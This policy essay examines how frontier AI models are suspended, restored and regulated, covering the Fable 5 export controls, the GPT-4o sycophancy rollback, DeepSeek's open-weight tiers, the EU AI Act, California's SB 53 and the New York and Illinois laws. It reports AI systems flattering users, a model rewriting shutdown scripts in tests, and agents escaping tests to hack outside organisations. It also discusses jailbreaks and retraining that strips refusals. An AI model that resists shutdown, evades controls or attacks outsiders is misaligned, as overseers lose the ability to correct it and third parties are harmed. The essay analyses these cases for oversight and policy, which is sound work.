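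In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards.

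### GPT-4o: a rollback after the tests had passed

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI wrote that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The fault involved no attacker and affected people who were using ChatGPT normally, unlike a jailbreak, which affects people who go looking for it.

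In its May 2, 2025 account, OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to reward answers that agree with them, and the new signal weakened the existing one that had been limiting flattery.

The update had passed OpenAI's standard offline evaluations and done well in A/B tests, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the good test results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

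The A/B test could hardly have caught the fault, because it measured whether users liked the answers and the fault was that the answers were overly agreeable. More users or a longer trial would not have fixed this. The testers' unease was the only independent evidence, and OpenAI had no rule that made it enough to delay the release. OpenAI later said it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch even when the metrics looked good.

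OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before each conversation) to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began the rollback, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. The whole process took about four days, most of it spent recognising the problem and deciding what to do.

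Users kept a working ChatGPT throughout the rollback, which made it much less disruptive than a suspension. It worked because the previous version didn't have the fault. A rollback would have been less useful against the Amazon jailbreak, since the older models could find the same flaws.

### Grok: national blocks and promises

In early January 2026, users of the social network X were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, Malaysia blocked it the next day, and the Philippines followed. Malaysia's communications regulator said it had already sent notices to X and xAI, and that in their replies the companies had relied mainly on users to report abuse.

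X first limited Grok's image generation on its network to paying subscribers. This made users easier to identify but left the harmful feature available to anyone who paid. On January 14, X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users, including subscribers.

The victims and the images already existed, so nobody had to estimate what a clever attacker might do, and the case for acting quickly was much stronger than it was for Fable 5. But a regulator can only order internet providers to block a service, not switch off part of it. The blocks therefore covered the whole chatbot, although the fault lay in one feature that only xAI and X could remove. People could also get around the blocks with a virtual private network or a similar workaround.

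The Philippines restored access to Grok after the developer agreed to remove the image-manipulation tools. Malaysia followed on January 23, saying that X had put the required safety measures in place and that the government would keep monitoring. Indonesia restored access on February 1, based on a letter from X describing its measures. The Indonesian government said it would test them and reserved the right to block Grok again.

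Indonesia's terms were the most useful for preventing a repeat because they combined a promise with testing and a stated consequence. They would have been stronger if the government had tested the measures before restoring access. Officials could run a simple test by submitting a fixed set of photographs, with the subjects' consent, and trying known prompts in several languages from free and paid accounts.

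### How fast a model can stop, and what stopping costs

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that a central system can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. These jobs run on OpenAI's own systems and have no outside customers, so the figure does not show how quickly OpenAI could withdraw a model from ChatGPT or from companies that have built products on it.

It also leaves out the time before anyone gives the order. In September, for example, OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the agent that had reached an outside chatbot. Anthropic took under five hours to remove Fable 5 after the letter arrived. Removing access faster doesn't shorten the time taken to decide, so a developer should report the time from the first warning to the decision separately from the time from the decision to the last user losing access.

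Fable 5's customers got no useful notice. They could switch to Opus 4.8, which stayed online, but a product built around one model may behave differently on another. Vetted defenders also lost Mythos 5, while attackers kept all their other tools. Andrew Bloster of the security company Black Duck told ITPro that security leaders around the world were now wary of depending on models that can disappear from the market (*Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*). According to Sobhan, some European lawmakers called the US government's power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI.

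A developer will look for reasons to delay even a necessary suspension if it would put customers out of business overnight. The developer can prepare by naming a replacement model, keeping that model available through the same interface, and telling customers how long-running jobs would be ended. An agent stopped halfway through moving a database, for example, could leave the customer worse off than if it had never started. Customers can also test their most important work on another company's model before they need to switch.

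### What to show before access returns

Before restoring access, the developer should show that it knows why the failure happened. OpenAI could do this for GPT-4o, at least in outline. For Fable 5, Anthropic described the reported behaviour as a borderline case, meaning that the filter had let through a kind of request it was set to block as a precaution.

The people who found the problem should then repeat the original attack on the exact version that users will get, and others should try new variations. Anthropic's figure of over 99% covers the technique in Amazon's report. It doesn't measure how well the classifier handles a different harmless-sounding request with the same purpose, such as asking the model to write tests for the code. Handling those requests matters more than blocking the last 1% of attempts that use the original wording, since an attacker who is refused will rephrase.

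The developer should also measure how many harmless requests the repair blocks by testing it on ordinary work from the people it is most likely to affect. Otherwise, officials can keep demanding broader filters without knowing how many harmless requests those filters block.

Stored records can show whether anybody exploited the weakness before it was fixed. Anthropic kept Fable 5 traffic for at least 30 days, so on July 1 it still had the records from the model's first three days in public. It could have searched them for the Amazon technique and checked what people did with the answers, but it did not report such a search when it described the redeployment. Finding no misuse would not have proved that the jailbreak was harmless, but finding several accounts using it against other people's software would have been strong evidence for the government's position.

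Whoever approves a model's return should state what would reverse that decision. Lutnick's condition that controls may return "if circumstances change" is too vague for Anthropic to plan around or for outsiders to check. A better condition would specify how severe a fault must be, which body confirms its severity, and how long Anthropic has to fix it before the government imposes restrictions.

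## Setting conditions when the weights will be published

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer filter requests, monitor use or suspend the model, so it has to settle nearly all the conditions before publication.

Publication also changes what the tests need to show. For a hosted model, Clymer and colleagues count the days that safeguards add to an attack. With published weights, that delay is roughly the time one person needs to retrain the model to stop refusing, because that person can share the altered copy with others. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* calls such guardrails "trivial to remove". A developer should therefore judge the model as if it had only the safeguards that the developer can show will survive retraining. The developer also has to consider that people may combine the same weights with much better tools two years later.

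### DeepSeek's three tiers

On December 3, 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy for deciding which weights to release. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) explains that DeepSeek approves publication separately from use through its website and API, so a model cleared for hosting may not qualify for download. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek tests what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough.

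DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest model anyone can download and with the leading models that companies offer only through controlled interfaces. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account of the resulting tiers.

| Tier | How the model compares | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety evaluation |
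| L2 | Equal to or above that model, but below the closed frontier | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the closed frontier | A red-line analysis showing a recorded safety margin, and the committee's approval |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek will not accept, and the safety margin is the distance between that line and the model's residual risk. If the residual risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

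*DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛* (赵, 2026) reports that each risk gets its own rating and that a model's overall ranking does not count. An L3 rating for cyberattacks alone is enough to trigger the strictest requirements. Rating each risk separately is sensible because a model with average general scores could still be the best hacking tool that anyone can download, and an overall ranking would hide that.

### When the reference models improve

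The tiers are based on the assumption that a model adds little danger if people can already get a stronger one, as are the clauses about rivals in other developers' policies. But the strongest open model keeps changing, so DeepSeek's requirements do too.

Suppose the strongest open model scores 50 on a hacking test, the best closed model scores 80, and a careful analysis would put the red line at 70. A DeepSeek model that scores 60 is L2 and gets a red-line analysis. A rival then skips this analysis and publishes a model that scores 75. DeepSeek's next model scores 74, which is above the red line, but it is rated L1 because the rival's open model scores higher. DeepSeek would still have to refuse publication if it found the risk unacceptable, but the L1 rules do not require the red-line analysis most likely to reveal such a risk.

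Progress in closed models can also relax the requirements on a model in the top tier. If the best closed model's score rises from 80 to 95, a model that scores 85 drops from L3 to L2, where a recorded margin is no longer an explicit requirement. A model's tier therefore depends heavily on which closed model it is compared with. A candidate would be less likely to be placed in L3 if it were compared with Mythos 5, which only vetted users can get, than with the filtered Fable 5.

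Rivals do publish models without much testing. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes how DeepSeek and Alibaba once released models within weeks of another open release, with similar capability but no comparable evaluations. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds no commonly adopted standard for when or how to publish advanced models. Under a policy like DeepSeek's, the least careful developer can lower the requirements for everyone who uses its model as a reference.

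As a partial remedy, DeepSeek's risk estimates record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, so its staff could notice when many small increases in risk had added up to a large one. A firmer remedy would be to require a red-line analysis for every model above a fixed level of ability, whatever rivals have published.

The comparison also depends on the choice of tests. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 did worse against leading US models on some benchmarks that DeepSeek's own report had left out, including one for cybersecurity. Unlike a developer advertising a model, one seeking an L1 rating has a reason to choose tests on which its model looks weak. CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw the results, and DeepSeek could do the same for its tier ratings.

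### Who checks the margin

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it invites outside experts when necessary (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). The staff who evaluate a model must be independent of those who manage its release. This gives the evaluators some protection, but the committee that approves their work still includes people with a commercial interest in publishing. 刘 doubts that companies will keep voluntary safety promises when these conflict with their business.

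DeepSeek records the margin internally and has not promised to publish the analysis. It relies on expert judgement and sets no numerical limits. Each model card (the document that describes a released model) must at least confirm that the evaluation took place, summarise the results and give reasons for the release. Outsiders can check that the card includes this information but can't use it to check the size of the margin.

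A margin also means little unless it is larger than the uncertainty in the estimate. Suppose a developer sets its red line at a 10% chance that a novice using the model completes some dangerous step, and its best estimate is 6%, with a plausible range of 2% to 14%. The developer hasn't shown that there is any margin, because the true chance could be above the red line. DeepSeek records the uncertainty and its sources, so an assessor with access to the file could make this check. For an L3 model, someone outside the company should make it before publication, because a mistake found later can't be corrected.

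### Removing the filters, and then the refusals

Every DeepSeek model being considered for publication must also undergo the tests without the filters used in the hosted version. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published a week before the policy, shows how much difference those filters can make. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, but it agreed the fee in advance and could not revise or veto the findings. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, also co-wrote the framework whose red-line categories DeepSeek refers to.

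Attackers who adapted their jailbreaks to the model cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. The filters improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. In tests of whether the model would allow a shutdown, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without filters and in 12% with them. Concordia AI advises caution in interpreting the shutdown results because the model often showed signs of recognising such tests.

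Concordia AI rated V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities below those of the best open and closed models in every area. Those results would probably have put it at L1 in each area, and DeepSeek could have published it without a red-line analysis. That may well have been reasonable for misuse, where capability matters most. The low ratings are less reassuring about shutdown, because a weaker model can still be more likely than a stronger one to resist its operators.

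Testing a model without filters still leaves its trained refusals in place, which a determined user would also remove. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to make the larger one as dangerous as it could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers retrained the model to do tasks related to biological threats using web browsing, and to solve hacking challenges. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High threshold in both areas. It may have been slightly better at biology than other open models, but it did not substantially advance what open models could do.

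This test is stricter than removing the filters, and probably cautious, since few attackers have OpenAI's staff and computing power. It also compared the model with a fixed threshold, using o3, as well as with what rivals had published. DeepSeek should add such a test at L2 and L3, and state how much computing power and what training material the testers used, because otherwise a developer could pass by retraining the model badly.

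### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If a model never learned how to make a pathogen, removing its refusals won't reveal the method. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. Earlier methods, which altered a model after its main training, had rarely survived more than a few dozen steps of harmful retraining.

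That makes filtering one of the few safeguards with good evidence that it can outlast publication. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the request or let them search for it. Filtering therefore protects more against a novice who doesn't know what to look for than against someone who already has the right papers. The models were also small, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary science.

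Filtering training data works better against biological misuse than against cyberattacks. A developer can leave out papers on enhancing viruses and still have a useful general model, but the skills needed to write an exploit overlap heavily with those needed to repair software. Filtering would probably do even less to prevent loss of control, which depends on the model's behavior as well as its knowledge.

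For L2 models, DeepSeek's policy is to prefer safeguards that still work after release, and the company says it already checks and filters its training text. To count this filtering as a release condition, an assessor would need to know which subjects the filter removed and how the model performs with a search tool after a stated amount of retraining.

### Conditions that remain after publication

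A licence can prohibit harmful uses, and an identifiable company has a reason to comply. DeepSeek's policy lists its licence and acceptable-use terms among its safeguards. But the company publishes its weights mainly under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the material as long as they keep the copyright notice. The MIT licence does not ban harmful uses, so any ban has to come from separate terms. Even a strict licence would do little to stop an anonymous criminal, because the developer would have to find them before enforcing it.

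Hosting companies have more practical control. Large models need expensive hardware, so many people use published weights on somebody else's servers. NVIDIA (2026) offers DeepSeek V4 Pro under its own agreement and makes users responsible for obeying the law. A host can also filter requests, keep records and close accounts. These controls cover only the host's customers, and a user whose requests are filtered can rent computing power elsewhere and run the same weights without a filter.

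Sites that distribute a model's weights can delete them, but usually too late. After the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. Transformer notes that the model was eventually taken down but that copies still circulated.

Governments can restrict exports, though this too works best before publication. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging Chinese approach with three levels: free release for basic capabilities, a security review for frontier ones, and domestic use only for the most sensitive models. The last level would be hard to maintain if many Chinese organisations held the weights, because one leak would make them available everywhere. How far Beijing will go is also uncertain. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight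 Models?* that observers have predicted a more closed Chinese industry since January 2025, yet open releases have continued.

So far, the White House's voluntary framework reportedly does not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. No company could obey an order like the one that took Fable 5 offline if people had already downloaded the model's weights.

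DeepSeek also says it will monitor public reports and research about its published models and accept complaints. What it learns can affect only later releases, so a useful trigger would specify what kind of confirmed misuse would make DeepSeek keep its next model's weights private.

### What a refusal to publish would cost

Published weights let outside researchers examine a model directly, retrain it and repeat one another's experiments without the developer's permission. Researchers did safety work this way on DeepSeek R1, a model close to the frontier. API access can't fully replace this, because the developer can change the model during a study or close the researcher's account.

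Open models also put pressure on prices. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost less than other models of similar capability. Startups and schools can adapt open models to their own needs, and a hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company.

The Fable 5 suspension strengthened the case for independence. Customers lost that model in an evening because of a dispute they had no part in, whereas no government or supplier could have switched off weights on their own machines. The danger of publishing weights has the same cause as this protection, so a developer can't offer customers a model that nobody can withdraw and also promise regulators that it can withdraw it. The independence is also incomplete, because customers can keep the current version but still depend on the developer for the next one. Meinhardt and Nong (2025) warn in *Beyond DeepSeek* that wide use of Chinese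 open models may create new patterns of reliance, and that Beijing's support for them may not last.

Whether open weights help defenders more than attackers is harder to settle. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Papadatos seems right about hospitals, which are slow to install even patches that are already available. Delangue's argument better fits organisations like Hugging Face, which have engineers who can deploy a new model during an attack.

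Most of these benefits come from a model's general usefulness, and many would remain after a delay. A developer could host a new model for six months, study how people try to misuse it, let outside researchers retrain copies under supervision, and publish the weights only if the results were good. DeepSeek's policy calls for considering a staged release at L2 but sets no minimum period. The delay would most harm users who need to run the newest model on their own machines, and it would protect nobody if a rival published an equally capable model in the meantime.

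## Making the conditions binding in the European Union and US states

DeepSeek wrote its own release policy and can rewrite it, as other developers have rewritten theirs. Laws in the European Union and three US states now limit this freedom. The EU's AI Act sets duties that apply whatever a company has promised. California, New York and Illinois rely more on the company's promises, requiring it to publish a safety policy and follow it.

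### The EU's duties before and after release

The AI Act covers general-purpose AI models offered in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Its heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and it presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Publishing the weights does not remove these duties. They took effect on August 2, 2025, a year before the European Commission could enforce them.

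The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Act leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary. Companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and other companies must show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta declined.

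The code's Safety and Security chapter sets out steps much like those in the companies' own policies. Before release, the developer assesses at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines levels of each risk, decides in advance which levels it will accept, and releases the model only if the remaining risk is acceptable with a safety margin. It then gives the AI Office a report on the model with its results and reasoning. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed or that no qualified evaluator was available.

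After release, the developer keeps monitoring the model and gives independent evaluators enough free access to study it. The deadline for a first report on an incident depends on the harm.

| What the model was involved in | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
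| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

Each deadline runs from when the company learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A breach has a shorter deadline than a death, presumably because the breach may still be spreading. These deadlines apply only to reporting to the AI Office, so a company could meet them all and still take weeks to stop the harm.

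Under the code, each developer also chooses its own risk limits. It must set limits and justify them to a regulator, but two companies could set quite different limits for the same risk.

### The Commission's powers and its first cases

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from a developer and evaluate its models. It can do the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts, and access can extend to the source code. It can order a developer to meet its obligations or reduce a risk, and it can restrict the sale of a model or withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a company for giving it incomplete or misleading information.

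An order to reduce a systemic risk requires a serious concern backed by an evaluation. The process is therefore slower than the US order that took Fable 5 offline within hours, but the company learns what the concern is and can respond to it.

The first cases concern testing inside the companies. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

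On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies". The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU.

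#### Does the Act reach a test?

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market, so some lawyers argue that both incidents fall outside it. But Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act uses this phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, so it is a poor fit for agents that escape by accident, even if they then hack real companies.

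The Commission probably has a better argument where the model was already on sale. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in its tests, on July 9, just before the break-in at Hugging Face. Once a model is on the market, its developer must assess and reduce its systemic risks, and a test that shows the model attacking outsiders is highly relevant to that assessment. OpenAI could reply that the model behaved this way only with its usual safeguards switched off, and that customers cannot switch them off. The Commission's argument is weaker still for the research model that OpenAI mainly used in these tests, because OpenAI never planned to release that model.

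If the lawyers are right, the EU has strong powers over the sale of a model but almost none over the stage at which the worst known incidents happened. Legislators created the exemption so that researchers could experiment without a regulator's approval. That reason seems much weaker when an experiment can break into somebody else's servers. An investigator should first establish whether and when each model in the two incidents went on the EU market.

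### California: a promise becomes a duty

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply to "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

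The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks of internal use. The law leaves the choice of thresholds and safeguards to the company, but a company that fails to comply with its own framework breaks the law, even if nobody is hurt. The state can therefore enforce a commitment such as "We will not release a model at this level without these safeguards", which the company could previously have quietly ignored.

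The company can still change the rule, but it has to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A company could therefore change its framework, release a model the next day and tell the public four weeks later. Anyone judging a release should ask for the version in force on the release date.

A large developer must publish a report by the time it releases a new model. The report must include any general restrictions on the model's use and summaries of the developer's risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators took part. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent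 risk of death or serious injury.

The state does not routinely audit any of this. It relies partly on reports from employees, and the law protects staff who work on these risks if they report a violation or a serious danger to the attorney general. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Smaller developers have some of the same duties, including incident reporting, but the penalty applies only to large ones.

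A fine of $1 million is tiny for a leading AI company. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could face an EU fine of up to $600 million, and California would have to prove 600 violations to reach the same amount. California's law does not specify whether a breach lasting 100 days counts as one violation or 100. For now, the embarrassment of losing such a case, and the documents it could make public, probably deter companies more than the fine does.

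### New York and Illinois

The original bill for New York's RAISE Act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul wanted something closer to California's law, and the version she signed in December 2025 cut the maximums to $1 million and $3 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the signed version also dropped outside audits and whistleblower protection from earlier drafts.

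Legislators did win a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Companies have 72 hours, and Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains that they must report an incident if they reasonably believe one has occurred. Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and would have required reports only for incidents that had definitely occurred.

New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to supervise developers, who must register with it and pay fees towards its costs, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. The office's power to issue regulations may be the law's most important feature, because the office could make the duties more precise without waiting for the legislature. The final version of the law dates from March 27, 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier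 AI Models*), and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Illinois's law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, largely repeats California's definitions and duties but adds an annual audit by an independent third party. The bill's text before final passage, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars any financial interest between auditor and developer and any payment that depends on the audit's result. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. It reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it deviated and how good its internal controls are. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

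Illinois's frontier AI safety law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The first published audit may therefore not appear until well into 2028, when the models it covers could be several generations old.

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
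| Training threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| In force | Duties 2025, enforcement 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits 2028 |
| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days, under the code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Regular outside check | Evaluators, under the code | None required | State office, but no audit | Annual audit |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

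State lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states' laws together set a national standard, since a developer is unlikely to build a separate model for Illinois. This seems right for published frameworks, which a company writes once. The standard may not last, however, because the White House has ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

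### Incidents that nobody has to report

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers theft of model weights or loss of control of a model, but only if someone is hurt or killed as a result. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if it does so outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

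The attack on Hugging Face may not have been reportable under this list. Nobody died, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The last category might apply, because the agents got around OpenAI's controls during a test designed to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But a company's lawyer could argue that exploiting a badly configured service is not deception, and that the incident did not show a higher risk of catastrophe. The Illinois bill sets a shorter deadline but uses the same definition, so the same doubt would arise.

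The EU code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches fits the attack much better, if the research exemption does not apply. If OpenAI learned on July 19, when its investigation began, that its models were involved, the code would have required a first report by July 24. California's rule would have required one by August 3, if it covered the incident at all.

The start of the reporting period is also open to dispute. The OpenAI team that saw forbidden internet access in late May could not have reported an attack that had not yet happened. But a company whose teams do not share warnings will tend to discover incidents later than one whose teams do, and so get more time to report them. A rule based on reasonable belief reduces this advantage only if the regulator counts what any responsible employee knew, not just what reached the legal department.

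Outsiders cannot easily check whether companies report incidents. California exempts the reports from its public records law to protect security and trade secrets. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary, but with the incidents anonymised and grouped together.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity at launch. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for safeguards against misalignment at that level, meaning measures to catch a model that deceives its developer, hides its abilities or sabotages work. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

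OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). On its reading, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it has both High hacking ability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said its tests and internal safety group had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

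Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that he did not find the documents ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It said OpenAI should have settled any doubt about the wording before the release.

OpenAI treated uncertainty about cybersecurity and autonomy differently. According to its *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold for cybersecurity but applied that level's safeguards anyway. It also had no definitive evidence about autonomy, but there it chose the interpretation that required less of the company. A company can be cautious on one question and not on another, but the framework should have told readers in advance how OpenAI would handle each uncertainty.

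The Midas Project is also right that the clarification came too late. If a company can wait until the day it releases a model to explain what its rule means, outsiders cannot hold it to that rule. Whether OpenAI broke the law still depends on what the framework required and whether the company's tests for autonomy were good enough.

No ruling or fine over the release appears to have followed the complaint, and the attorney general's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Doubts about the same safeguard returned after the attack on Hugging Face, when experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented it for large-scale internal use (Fortune, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, 2026).

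### California's suit under older laws

In response to the July attack, California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in mid-November.

The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. One likely reason is that SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines, whereas these laws let the state ask a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models. They also do not require 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

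The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also states that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint's opening pages do not define loss of control, so the figure could include many minor cases. If even a few resembled the July attack, they would show how much SB 53's definition of an incident leaves out.

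California and the EU have had the same difficulty getting information. California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. Johnson (2026) reported the suit in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* before OpenAI had commented, and no court has yet tested the claims. But if the state has to sue to learn how many incidents there were, the reporting duty is not giving it the evidence SB 53 was meant to produce.

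### When a vague promise is safer than a precise one

One good reason to base the law on a company's own policy is that the company knows its systems better than a legislature does. Another is that safeguards change quickly. For instance, a law requiring filters to read requests and answers separately would have become an obstacle once exchange classifiers worked better. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the approach as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before choosing firmer rules. It treats how detailed companies' frameworks should be as one of the questions California still has to settle.

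A company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Suppose one company promises to suspend a model within 24 hours of confirming a universal jailbreak, and another promises to "respond appropriately". If the first takes 30 hours, it has broken its framework and may owe $1 million. A court would struggle to find a violation by the second even if it took three weeks. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the law's requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice".

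It is hard to tell whether companies have already responded to this incentive. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, but it cited competition, which is a plausible explanation even without the law. Companies also have reasons to keep their rules precise, since customers and staff need to know what the rules are.

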